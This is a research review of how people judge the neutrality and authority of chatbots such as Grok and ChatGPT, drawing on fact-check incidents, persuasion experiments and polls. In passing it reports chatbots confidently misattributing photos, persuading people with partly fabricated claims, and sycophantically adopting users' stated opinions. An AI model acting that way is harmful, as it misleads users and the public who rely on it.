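# How users perceive neutrality and authority in AI chatbot outputs

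## What does it mean for a chatbot to seem neutral or authoritative?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok answer questions about elections, wars and public figures, and readers have to decide how far to trust the answers. Their trust depends mainly on whether they see the chatbot as neutral and authoritative. Perceived neutrality is the degree to which a user believes that an answer, or a whole system, favours no side. A source has epistemic authority when people accept its word as a reason to believe something. Much of this judging happens in public. On X, formerly Twitter, anyone can tag Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, beneath a post and ask whether the post is true. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of users do so every day.

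On June 9, 2025, Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, posted two photographs of soldiers asleep on a crowded floor and wrote that President Trump had sent them to Los Angeles without food or a place to sleep. When a user asked Grok where the picture came from, Grok's reply placed it in Afghanistan in 2021, according to a WIRED report quoted in beSpacific's *AI Chatbots Are Making LA Protest Disinformation Worse*. ChatGPT gave another user the same location, along with a date and the name of a military image archive. Newsom's critics shared the answers as proof that he had lied, but the San Francisco Chronicle had published the photographs the same day. *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025) reports that PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, searched the archive and found no match.

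The user who had posted the ChatGPT screenshot retracted the claim after looking at the Chronicle's report. In *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*, Al Jazeera counted 434 replies tagging Grok under Newsom's post and found that some users instead lashed out at Grok after it corrected itself. Those users apparently considered its original, wrong answer impartial.

### Accuracy, slant, neutrality and authority

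Discussions of chatbot "bias" tend to confuse four things. Accuracy is whether an answer matches the facts. Measured slant is a lean that researchers find by testing a model's answers, whether or not users notice it. Perceived neutrality and epistemic authority depend on the audience, so they can change even when the answer stays the same.

The Newsom thread is a case of authority without accuracy, and a later case involved more prominent people. In October 2025, Grok's replies to users wrongly described a new aerial shot on the news channel MSNBC as 2017 footage that the channel had passed off as new. Senator Ted Cruz was among those who repeated the charge, in a post since deleted, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*.

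A chatbot can also be accurate without being seen as neutral. Grok once said that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that this has been true since at least 2001. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it.

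Researchers can measure a chatbot's political slant without studying whether users perceive it. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models sort news articles by political lean. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They recognised "Far Left" articles 19.2% of the time and "Far Right" articles only 2.0% of the time. Someone who asks a chatbot about a single article is unlikely to notice a pattern that appears only across a large set.

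Users can treat a chatbot as authoritative even when they notice its political lean. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, gave Americans two fact-checking chatbots, one built to lean left and one to lean right. Most participants could tell which was which, but their trust in a headline still moved toward the chatbot's verdict, even when its politics differed from their own. A chatbot can also seem neutral without seeming authoritative. One that declines to answer, for example, favours no side but gives users no reason to believe anything.

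### What makes a source credible

Persuasion research has a standard account of why people believe some speakers and discount others. In 1953, Carl Hovland and colleagues, psychologists at Yale, divided source credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise is how capable the audience thinks the speaker is of making correct statements, and trustworthiness is how confident the audience is that the speaker intends to communicate their honest view. Both are perceptions, and they vary independently. A patient may think a surgeon is highly skilled but still doubt her advice to have an operation she would be paid to perform.

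In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. More students moved toward an article's position when it was attributed to a source they trusted, but this difference had disappeared about a month later.

Perceived neutrality is mostly a matter of trustworthiness rather than expertise. A user who thinks Grok invents facts doubts its expertise, while a user who thinks it repeats its owner's opinions doubts its trustworthiness. A single exchange can affect these judgments differently. In March 2026, Grok misidentified a video of burning oil in Tehran as footage of a 2017 California wildfire. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, told the chatbot to revise its answer, but it repeated the claim in its next reply, RTÉ reported. An onlooker might take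 the repeated error as a sign of independence from the company, though it was not a sign of competence.

The trustworthiness part of the 1953 definition is hard to apply to a chatbot, because trustworthiness concerns the speaker's intent and it is unclear whose intent a user should consider. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance of generative AI*, a study of health advice, treats generative AI as a "composite source". Users respond to the conversational agent, the company's platform, the claimed training material, how the company presents the product, and on-screen cues about evidence or doubt. One person reading a Grok reply may therefore be judging the text, while another reading the same reply is judging Elon Musk. A third may decide that no one's intent is involved, relying on the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut that a machine is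 objective because it is a machine.

Authority is more than credibility. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* defines epistemic trust as willingness to treat a source as a legitimate knower, whose claims can guide belief and action. Doctors have traditionally had that standing in medicine. X users give a chatbot similar standing when they post a screenshot of its reply to end an argument.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

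Where the photographs were taken is a question of fact. To answer it neutrally, a chatbot applies the same standard of evidence whichever side benefits, and it may well conclude that one side is wrong. Whether the president should have sent the troops is a question of value, which photographs can't settle. A neutral answer to that question usually treats the competing positions fairly and endorses none, though researchers have tried to define this more precisely. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) contrast the factual question of whether climate change is occurring with the value question of whether one favours carbon taxes.

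Chatbots can go wrong by treating a settled question as an open one. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Musk tweeting memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini left it to each individual to decide. The political scientist Andrew Hall uses the case in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* to argue that neutrality and truth are different goals. He says chatbots should set out the trade-offs when a question depends on competing values and state the conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. The example is a little odd for this purpose, since "harm to society" is partly a value judgement. The even-handed reply is absurd because almost nobody disagrees about the answer. The practical test may therefore be whether a real dispute exists, more than whether the question is factual.

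A chatbot can seem biased even when it treats a question as open. In May 2025, a Grok reply called it "subjective" whether Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, was "really" a Christian. It included specific points from Greene's critics, such as her defence of January 6, and said that supporters "may see her stances as faith-driven". Greene answered that Grok was "left leaning", according to PinkNews' *Marjorie Taylor Greene argues with AI chatbot over whether she’s a ‘real’ Christian* (2025). The reply may have presented the supporters' case in less detail, or Greene's reaction may reflect the hostile media effect, the tendency of committed people on both sides to see the same coverage as biased against them. One exchange is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

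People also disagree about which kind of question they are looking at. One participant in the study by Stray and colleagues rejected a two-sided answer on school vouchers because they thought there was only one side to consider. Disputes that look factual are often about whom to believe. When Musk complained about the political violence answer, he objected to its sources, the "legacy media", and Stray and colleagues suspect that most factual disputes are of this type. If they are right, a correct and well-sourced answer will still look partisan to anyone who rejects the sources.

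### Where a lean comes from, and what a user can see of it

A chatbot's answers can become slanted at four points. The first is the training text, the large body of writing from which a model learns to produce language. According to an expert cited in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), Grok learned partly from posts on X, where misinformation is common. Companies can filter this material, but the researcher Shayne Longpre, in remarks reported by The Independent, explained that most hesitate to remove much of it early on and prefer to shape the model's behaviour after training.

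A political slant can also enter during this later tuning. People, or other models applying a company's written rules, rate sample answers, and further training pushes the model toward the kind rated highest. If the raters share a view of what a reasonable answer on immigration sounds like, the model will tend to pick it up, even if nobody intended that.

Later still, the company writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user writes to it. A company can rewrite this prompt in minutes, and one sentence can change the model's answers a great deal. Over the July 4 weekend of 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased".

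Finally, the chatbot retrieves web sources while it composes an answer. Grok 3 drew on news outlets and popular X posts to answer questions about the news, according to Longpre. Mantzarlis found that in 2026 Grok still relied on Wikipedia and Reuters, both of which Musk has disparaged.

The system prompt and the retrieved sources are enough to give a chatbot a political lean that users recognise. He et al. built two chatbots on the same model, OpenAI's GPT 5.1, instructing one to reflect left-leaning principles and the other right-leaning principles, and limiting each one's searches to outlets with matching politics. Both still labelled most headlines correctly, because their instructions also told them to cite fact-checking sites where possible. The right-leaning version was somewhat less accurate on true headlines, at 80% to 86% compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning version.

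Users can see very little of this. The retrieved sources are the most visible part, if the chatbot lists them, but the list does not show what the search left out. He and colleagues added coloured badges showing each outlet's politics. Without such badges, readers have to know the outlets' politics already.

Users can see a chatbot's system prompt only if the company publishes it or the chatbot discloses it. In February 2025, users of X found a line in Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer said the company had removed the line once users pointed it out, and Fortune (2025) noted that xAI left the prompts open to review. After another incident in May, xAI said it would publish them on GitHub. Readers still have to trust the company that the published prompt is the one in use. In practice, users cannot see the training text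 or the tuning. When they call a chatbot "woke" or "truth-seeking", they are mostly inferring how it was built, based on its answers and what they know about its owner.

### How researchers measure perception

The simplest method is to ask people to rate answers. Stray and colleagues showed 7,434 Americans four AI answers each, without naming the model. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "This AI response is fair" on a five-point scale. Researchers can collect ratings of many answers from many kinds of people, but it is hard to know what they measure. Approval, fairness and perceived bias were closely correlated, much as ratings of accuracy, fairness and objectivity are in older research on news. A low fairness score may mean only that the reader disagreed with the answer. Participants rated an answer that argued only for their own side almost exactly as fair as one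 that presented both sides.

Ratings can also place the chatbot itself on a political scale. He and colleagues asked participants for their own leaning and for the chatbot's, each on a seven-point scale, and took the difference:

*perceived distance = |own leaning − perceived leaning of the chatbot|*

The distance between a participant's own ideology and the ideology they perceive in a chatbot is a useful measure of perceived disagreement, but it doesn't measure neutrality. A slightly liberal participant who thinks the chatbot is moderate is at distance 1, while a strong conservative who thinks it is strongly conservative is at distance 0, despite seeing it as partisan.

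In paired comparisons, participants read two answers side by side and judge how they differ in slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes 180,126 such evaluations by 10,007 Americans, covering 24 models and 30 political topics. People probably find it easier to judge which of two answers leans further than to score either one, and researchers can use the results to rank the models. But a ranking doesn't show whether people consider any of the models neutral. If both answers lean left, the comparison identifies the one that leans less, and researchers need a further question to learn whether anyone thinks it neutral. Participants also saw anonymised answers, so the results don't include the effect of a name like "Grok" or "ChatGPT", which may be a large part of what people react to in ordinary use.

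Hall reports in Free Systems that models' grades for political bias frequently differ from what Americans perceive in the same text. Although automated grading would be cheaper than either method, its grades should therefore be classed as measured slant rather than perceived slant.

To study authority, researchers measure a belief before and after people use the chatbot. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but by only 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who had first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The model and its instructions were the same, and participants were randomly assigned to see the warning, so the warning caused the difference.

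A chatbot that changes people's beliefs does not necessarily improve them. When the chatbots in He and colleagues' study wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale, roughly as much as a correct verdict raised it. Both experiments also measured the result in the same session and required people to converse with the chatbot, whereas people outside a study can stop using a chatbot they distrust.

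*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) examined 1,671,841 fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, a rival chatbot available on X, between February and September 2025. Grok's users were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity's users. People made these choices outside a laboratory, but their motives are unclear. A Republican may choose Grok because it seems neutral, because it seems friendly, or because it is the name they know.

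He and colleagues ran a controlled version in which 293 people chose between two chatbots after seeing only a list of the outlets each would consult. Most liberals (88.8%) chose the left-leaning chatbot, and most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one. About a quarter of moderates chose the right-leaning chatbot, and the rest chose the left-leaning one. Moderates might be the group most likely to want a neutral source, but the study did not offer one.

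## Why do people take a machine to be impartial?

Many people assume that chatbots are neutral because they are computer programs. Communication researchers were studying this assumption about machines long before ChatGPT, mostly with news that a machine had supposedly selected or written. Their experiments suggest that labeling a source as a machine makes it look less biased to some readers but does little to make them believe it.

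### How the shortcut works

S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Penn State, described the machine heuristic in 2008 as part of the MAIN model, a theory of how people judge what they see on screens. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) explains that, in this model, interface features act as cues that trigger mental shortcuts, which shape how credible the content seems. With a chatbot, a cue such as the name "ChatGPT" signals that the source is a machine. This calls up a stereotype of machines as systematic, accurate and free of ideology, so the user judges the answer objective without checking it.

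If this account is right, the cue should work best on people who already hold the stereotype. That is consistent with one of Sundar's experiments, publicised by Penn State, in which 160 participants made airline reservations through either a human or a computerised travel agent. Those who believed more strongly beforehand that machines are trustworthy were more willing to give the computerised agent their credit card number, but the belief made no difference when the agent was human. The experiment concerned privacy, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it applies to politics.

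The stereotype is partly unflattering. Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a seven-item scale for how strongly a person relies on the shortcut and identified six sets of words that people associate with machines, labelled expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. "Expert" and "fair" correspond roughly to the two parts of source credibility, expertise and trustworthiness. "Rigid" could count against a machine wherever people want judgement or mercy. According to a Penn State talk notice, Sundar has since discussed both positive and negative machine heuristics, which lead users to trust AI too much or too little. The theory risks being able to explain any result after the fact, so it is informative only if it predicts which associations a given cue will call up.

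### A speaker with nothing to gain

People can also conclude that a chatbot is impartial because it doesn't seem to want anything, whereas a senator wants votes and a columnist may want one party to win. PsyPost's *Scientists trained AI to talk people out of conspiracy theories* suggests that people find computers more trustworthy because they don't perceive them as having an "agenda". Madhyamam's *People trust machines more than humans for sharing data* gives a similar explanation for the travel agent result, which is that people may believe machines don't gossip or have designs on their private information.

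A user may think that a chatbot often gets facts wrong and still consider it impartial, because they see no reason for it to deceive anyone. In *Trusting machines versus humans*, Hidalgo argues that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In his experiments, people rated human biases as slightly more harmful and less moral than those of machines. A slanted answer from a chatbot might therefore provoke less anger than the same words from a columnist.

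The assumption that a machine is impartial is fragile, though, because a chatbot has an owner. Someone who reads Grok's answers as Elon Musk's opinions can judge his intentions.

### AI bylines and partisan readers

The hostile media effect, in which committed people see bias even in balanced coverage, provides a demanding test of the machine heuristic. In an early study, published online in 2021 and in print in 2023, Cloudy, Banks and Bowman showed people with strong views a Facebook preview of a news story about abortion, with a neutral headline and a supposed author. Attributing the story to an AI journalist activated the machine heuristic, and participants who relied more on it perceived less bias. The reduction was larger among people with more extreme attitudes.

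The effect was indirect. The researchers assigned the byline at random, but they couldn't assign people's beliefs about machines, so the link between those beliefs and perceived bias is a correlation. The same team found the pattern in two more experiments, with 235 and 279 American adults, reported in *Ai journalists and reduction of perceived hostile media bias* (2022). Political distance from the source also changed the effect, but in different ways for abortion and COVID-19 vaccine mandates.

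*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* describes two experiments that used a full article, because a neutral headline gives partisans very little to object to. The article, supposedly from USA Today, set out three arguments for gun regulation and three against. Only the byline varied, naming a human journalist, an AI called JAMIE, or both. On a seven-point scale, the AI byline reduced perceived bias by 0.53 points among 408 Americans and by 0.38 points among another 789.

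The joint byline produced no overall reduction in either experiment. The researchers suggest that readers may suspect the journalist of using the AI's information selectively. If so, readers trust the machine to be neutral only while they believe that no person is involved, but people are always involved to some extent in a commercial chatbot.

The researchers had predicted that people who liked AI would respond most to the AI byline, but the reduction appeared only among people with negative or moderate attitudes. They suggest that a competent article exceeded these readers' low expectations. Another possible explanation is a scoring error. The attitude scale, as printed, runs from 1 for agreement to 7 for disagreement with statements such as "Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind", and the methods section doesn't mention reversing the scores. If nobody reversed them, the result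 is the one the researchers predicted. Both experiments also date from autumn 2022, when few people had used a modern chatbot.

A machine byline can reduce perceived bias without increasing trust. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, an experiment on political news, participants trusted human journalists more than AI journalists but considered the AI journalists less biased. People may see a source as impartial and still find it incompetent or cold.

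### ChatGPT's verdict beside a headline

People who read news on social media see several signals of credibility at once. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, tested how a chatbot's verdict compares with the others. Their 1,000 participants each rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10, along with their willingness to share them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions:

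- no credibility signal
- a label from GroundNews, a service that classifies news by political lean
- the same GroundNews labels with the lean reversed
- ChatGPT's assessment of the headline as accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate

Each headline also came with a randomly chosen level of likes, shares and comments.

The title overstates the accuracy results. GroundNews labels raised perceived accuracy the most, with ChatGPT close behind, though ChatGPT had the larger effect on willingness to share. Likes, shares and comments had no significant effect on either rating, perhaps because the numbers on a survey page don't come from people the participants know.

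Hoq and colleagues report most of their results as F statistics, which show whether an effect is distinguishable from chance but not how large it is. An F statistic can be converted into an approximate share of the variation in ratings, setting aside what other factors explain:

*share = (F × df₁) / (F × df₁ + df₂)*

The degrees of freedom reported with each F are df₁ and df₂. For the type of signal, F is 8.84 (df₁ = 2, df₂ = 15,345), which gives a share of about 0.1%. For ChatGPT's verdict, among people who saw one, F is 831.62 (df₁ = 3, df₂ = 5,062), which gives about 33%. Participants apparently paid far more attention to whether ChatGPT called the headline accurate than to which kind of signal they had.

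The 33% is probably an overestimate of ChatGPT's influence. ChatGPT presumably judged the less plausible headlines "inaccurate", and readers would have doubted many of those anyway. Assigning the verdicts at random would have separated the effect of the verdict from the effect of the headline's plausibility.

Participants' politics affected their responses to GroundNews labels more than their responses to ChatGPT's assessments. The labels were effective when a headline matched the participant's politics and less effective when it didn't, and they were less persuasive for conservatives than for liberals and moderates. ChatGPT's assessments produced similar ratings across the political groups. Hoq and colleagues infer that people perceived ChatGPT as more neutral, but they didn't ask participants about neutrality. GroundNews labels also name a political side, which invites a partisan reaction,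 whereas ChatGPT assessed accuracy. A human fact-checker who gave the same verdicts as ChatGPT might also have produced similar ratings across the groups.

Politics still affected how people used ChatGPT's verdicts. Ratings rose when ChatGPT called a headline from the participant's own side accurate and dropped sharply when it called one inaccurate, and liberals reacted most strongly to negative verdicts. But by the same formula, the interaction between verdict and political identity explains less than 1% of the variation. ChatGPT also raised perceived accuracy less among highly educated people and heavy users of social media.

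### Authority in the wording

Most users ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they can't judge its answer directly. Economists use the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer can't observe. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026), a conceptual essay, draws on earlier research that applies this idea to algorithmic advice. Users who can't judge the advice itself rely on surface cues such as a professional interface, fluent language and a confident tone.

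These cues are reasonable guides to human expertise. Someone who can write three clear paragraphs about tariff law has usually studied it. A language model can write such paragraphs about almost anything, including events that never happened, so its fluency is much weaker evidence of knowledge. Readers may also take its encyclopaedic tone as a sign of neutrality, because they know that tone from reference books, whose writers leave out their own opinions.

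A chatbot's wording can impress people who would still rather consult a person. Bertina and Shakeri describe a study in which participants compared ChatGPT's and columnists' answers to 50 dilemmas from newspaper advice columns. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more balanced, complete and helpful, but still preferred to take their own problems to a human.

Citations are another cue, and readers can count them without opening any. The fact-checking chatbots that He and colleagues built opened every answer with a verdict and nearly always cited at least three sources. When a chatbot wrongly called a false headline true, participants' trust in the headline rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and by 0.27 in the other. Correct verdicts on false headlines lowered trust by 0.78 and 0.85 points. Wrong verdicts therefore changed trust in false headlines less than correct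 verdicts did, but this wasn't the case for true headlines.

Participants' trust also changed when the chatbot declined to reach a conclusion. A verdict of "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines by 0.49 and 0.66 points in the two experiments. For true headlines, trust fell by 0.63 points in one experiment and rose by 0.19 in the other. Admitting uncertainty evidently affects what readers believe, and some may take "unverifiable" as a polite way of saying "false".

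He and colleagues connect their results to the machine heuristic and note that language models tend to sound certain even when wrong. The experiments can't show how much this certainty mattered, because almost every answer combined a verdict, citations and fluent prose. To find out, researchers would need to give people the same wrong answer with and without sources, or with and without a hedge.

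People don't always defer to an AI that sounds confident. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes an experiment on how far people depart from an AI's assessments. Participants wrongly rejected the AI's confident accusations, and those who worked with a less accurate AI were more inclined to think their own judgements better than the AI's. People may be reluctant to accuse someone based on an AI's judgement, even a confident one. This could limit a chatbot's authority in politics, where correcting a claim often implies that a named person lied.

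### The label or the arguments?

Chatbots can change people's beliefs even when people think they are talking to a human, which suggests that being seen as a machine is not the main reason chatbots are persuasive. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people who held a conspiracy belief or another poorly supported belief. Each person talked with a language model that used facts and evidence to argue against the belief, and was randomly told that it was either an AI tool or a human expert. The conversations reduced belief under both descriptions. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, cites this result alongside another study that attributes the effect mainly to the factual content of the replies.

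Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Influence?*, studied 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind?*, participants changed their beliefs more when they thought the source was a human expert, but not when they thought it was ChatGPT. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots reduce such beliefs despite being perceived as AI. An earlier analysis of 121 experiments, cited in *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?*, found AI agents about as persuasive as human ones.

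The AI label therefore seems to add little or nothing to persuasion and may reduce it. But Boissin and Goel compared the machine with a human expert, who already has authority. On a contested political question, a user's alternative to a chatbot is often a journalist or a partisan, and a machine might be more persuasive than either. These experiments also measured changes in belief rather than perceived neutrality. A label could make an answer seem less biased without making it more convincing, as in the Walter Cronkite experiment.

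Labels can affect how people assess an argument. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants evaluated comments containing fallacious reasoning and gave lower trust ratings to those labelled "AI" than to those labelled "Human+AI". The participants reported high familiarity with computers and AI, so familiarity doesn't seem to be enough to stop people relying on the label.

People may weigh evidence poorly even when a label has little effect on them. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) reports that chatbots in this study and another large one persuaded people by overwhelming them with factual claims, some fabricated, rather than by tailoring arguments to their personalities.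 Someone who accepts a fabricated statistic is responding to what looks like evidence. If readers can't check the claims, the number and precision of those claims act as cues to authority, much like a confident tone.

### People who doubt the machine

Researchers call a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's "algorithm appreciation", and the opposite "algorithm aversion". News readers mostly show aversion. *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) cites two meta-analyses in which readers found AI news slightly less credible than human news.

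Zoizner and colleagues tested whether people would prefer news from a machine to news from outlets on the other political side. They showed 2,011 Americans pairs of invented Facebook posts attributed to Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious "AI News", which supposedly published without human intervention. Half chose the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half chose the one they would rather read.

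| Source of the post | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet on the participant's own side | 64% | 58% |
| "AI News" | 41% | 45% |
| Outlet on the opposing side | 40% | 42% |

A figure of 50% would mean no preference, so participants avoided AI News about as much as the opposing side's outlets. This held even for people who generally trusted AI. Even if some participants considered AI News impartial, that wasn't enough to make them choose it. However, the other outlets were familiar names, and people may have distrusted AI News partly because they had never heard of it, which isn't a problem for ChatGPT. But unfamiliarity can't fully explain the distrust, because naming a human author instead of an AI one made a post 11 percentage points more likely to be chosen as trustworthy.

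*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of why people accept or reject a machine's impartiality, because respondents were asked to explain their views. In June 2025, the researchers surveyed 488 Germans, who read about a tenant and a landlord who each consult an AI about their dispute. When the two can't agree, another AI tool mediates without a human judge. Respondents also rated whether AI recommendations are trustworthy, fair and unbiased. The average was 2.92 on a five-point scale, just below the midpoint, compared with 3.20 for similar statements about the German legal system.

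Some respondents described the impartial machine almost as the theory does. One praised its "incorruptibility", which matches the idea of a speaker with nothing to gain. Another argued from competence, writing that "AI takes much more into account than a judge could". Overall, respondents treated more neutral decisions as only a secondary benefit, well behind savings in time and money for mediation.

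The doubters rarely accused the AI of favouring a side. One accepted that it takes a neutral position but said it has only the information people give it, which may be fake. Another noticed that an AI often adopts an opinion once a user states it (sycophancy) and concluded that it is "easily manipulated". A third observed that an AI given two conflicting accounts can't tell whether someone is lying. These respondents thought a machine with no preferences of its own could still give an unfair result, because its answer would favour whoever supplied the more convenient story.

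Other respondents objected to the detachment because they wanted a judge who could understand the emotional and social side of a conflict. The lack of a human element was the second most common risk they raised about AI mediation, after errors. The stereotype that machines are rigid probably matters more in a rental dispute than in a question about where a photograph was taken.

Respondents who considered AI fairer were more willing to accept it. Each point of perceived fairness was associated with about 0.3 points more agreement, on a five-point scale, that the benefits of legal AI outweigh its risks. Self-rated knowledge of AI and frequency of use had no significant association with acceptance. The survey can't establish which attitude came first, and some respondents may have called AI fair because they already liked the idea of a quicker, cheaper settlement.

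## How neutral do users think chatbots are?

Most Americans tell pollsters they distrust chatbots on politics, and Democrats and Republicans distrust them about equally. These polls rarely separate doubts about accuracy from doubts about bias. Political scientists have studied bias on its own by hiding the chatbots' names and asking people to judge the answers. Readers in both parties mostly thought the answers leaned left.

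### Polls about trust

AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 American adults, compares trust in 15 sources of information about the government. Chatbots ranked last, with 7% of respondents trusting them a great deal or quite a bit, compared with 15% for the president and 27% for public television and radio. However, the share who had little or no confidence that AI-generated information is reliable and factual fell from 64% in 2024 to 49% in 2026.

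Distrust of chatbots doesn't seem to be only about accuracy. In the same survey, 16% said that chatbots' results are always or often based on facts, and 18% said the same of media reporting. Yet about three times as many people trusted national newspapers (20%) or national TV news (22%) as trusted chatbots. People may also want something else from a source, such as a track record or someone to hold responsible for mistakes. Few people regard AI as impartial, either. While 39% were extremely or very likely to consider information factual if it came from a nonpartisan source, only 9% said the same of information verified by an AI bot or agent.

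Trust in chatbots hardly varies by party, which is unusual for a source of American news. In an October 2025 survey of 2,954 people, about one in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents alike trusted political information from chatbots most of the time or just about always (Shin, 2026, *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*). More than half of Democrats trusted traditional media that often, compared with roughly a quarter of Republicans. Trust in chatbots varied more by age, at 17% among adults under 30 and 6% among those aged 65 and over.

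The Center Square's *Poll*, conducted in June 2026, found that 57% of voters had little or no trust in AI to provide "accurate and unbiased" information. Because the question combined accuracy and bias, the result doesn't show how many voters doubted AI's neutrality. Someone who thinks chatbots are unbiased but inaccurate would give the same answer as someone who thinks they are biased.

In Verasight's March 2026 poll, *Views on AI in elections*, 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. Independents were the least comfortable, although they might seem to have the most use for a neutral adviser. Similarly, in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, only 9% of undecided voters said they were likely to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of those voting for Democrats and 17% of those voting for Republicans.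 Undecided voters were also less likely to look for information anywhere else, so the difference may reflect a lack of interest in politics.

All these respondents were American. The German survey described earlier found milder opinions, but it concerned legal AI rather than politics.

Glauser (2026) notes in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that far less is known about how the public views AI fact-checking than about how it views human fact-checkers. Cameron Martel, a marketing professor at Johns Hopkins, and colleagues found that both Democrats and Republicans preferred experts to laypeople as judges of misleading posts. But participants could consider a jury of laypeople at least as trustworthy as experts if it was large, its members had consulted one another, and it represented political groups equally. A chatbot has no members, so it can't earn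 trust by balancing their politics.

People sometimes follow fact-checkers they distrust. In an earlier study of more than 14,000 Americans, Martel found that warning labels reduced the sharing of false headlines by over 16% even among people with low trust in fact-checkers. Poor poll ratings therefore don't mean people will ignore a chatbot's verdict. Glauser reports that the launch of the Grok bot on X in March 2025 coincided with a substantial fall in submissions to Community Notes, the platform's system of user-written corrections. Some users may have replaced Community Notes with Grok, though the timing alone can't establish this. X users who consult Grok are also an unusual group. Only 4% of AP-NORC's respondents said they would first check news about the midterm elections with a chatbot, while 37% named an internet search.

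### How readers scored 24 models

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford studied perceived bias directly in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the study behind the Model Slant dashboard mentioned earlier. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. One question, quoted in Shibu's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (2025), was whether the federal minimum wage should "be significantly increased or remain at its current level". Others concerned the death penalty, school vouchers, transgender rights and whether Russia is an ally. Just over 10,000 Americans compared pairs of anonymous answers, making an average of 18 judgements each.

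In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer says participants identified which of the two answers was more biased, or said that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of any bias. The "neither" option let them call both answers neutral instead of only ranking them.

The researchers averaged these judgements to give each model a slant score. In a simplified version, a judgement counts as −1 if the reader thinks the answer favours Democrats, +1 if it favours Republicans and 0 if it favours neither:

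*slant = (Republican judgements − Democratic judgements) / all judgements*

Suppose a model receives 100 judgements, with 30 Democratic, 13 Republican and 57 "neither". Its slant is (13 − 30) / 100 = −0.17. The score would be the same with 17 Democratic judgements and 83 "neither", or with 58 Democratic, 41 Republican and one "neither". It measures only the balance of opinion, so it can hide a great deal of disagreement. It also depends on the other answers in the study, because a mild answer may look neutral beside a strongly partisan one.

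OpenAI's o3 had an actual score of −0.17. Readers saw a Democratic slant in its answers on 27 topics and no slant on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, with no slant on 21 topics, a Democratic slant on six and a Republican slant on three. If the actual scale runs from −1 to 1, as in the simplified version, even o3's slant was modest. Readers mostly agreed on its direction, but it was weaker than news coverage of "left-wing bias" might suggest.

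In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Harrison (2025) reports that readers perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven of them. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. xAI's models had the second strongest, although Musk has promised neutrality.

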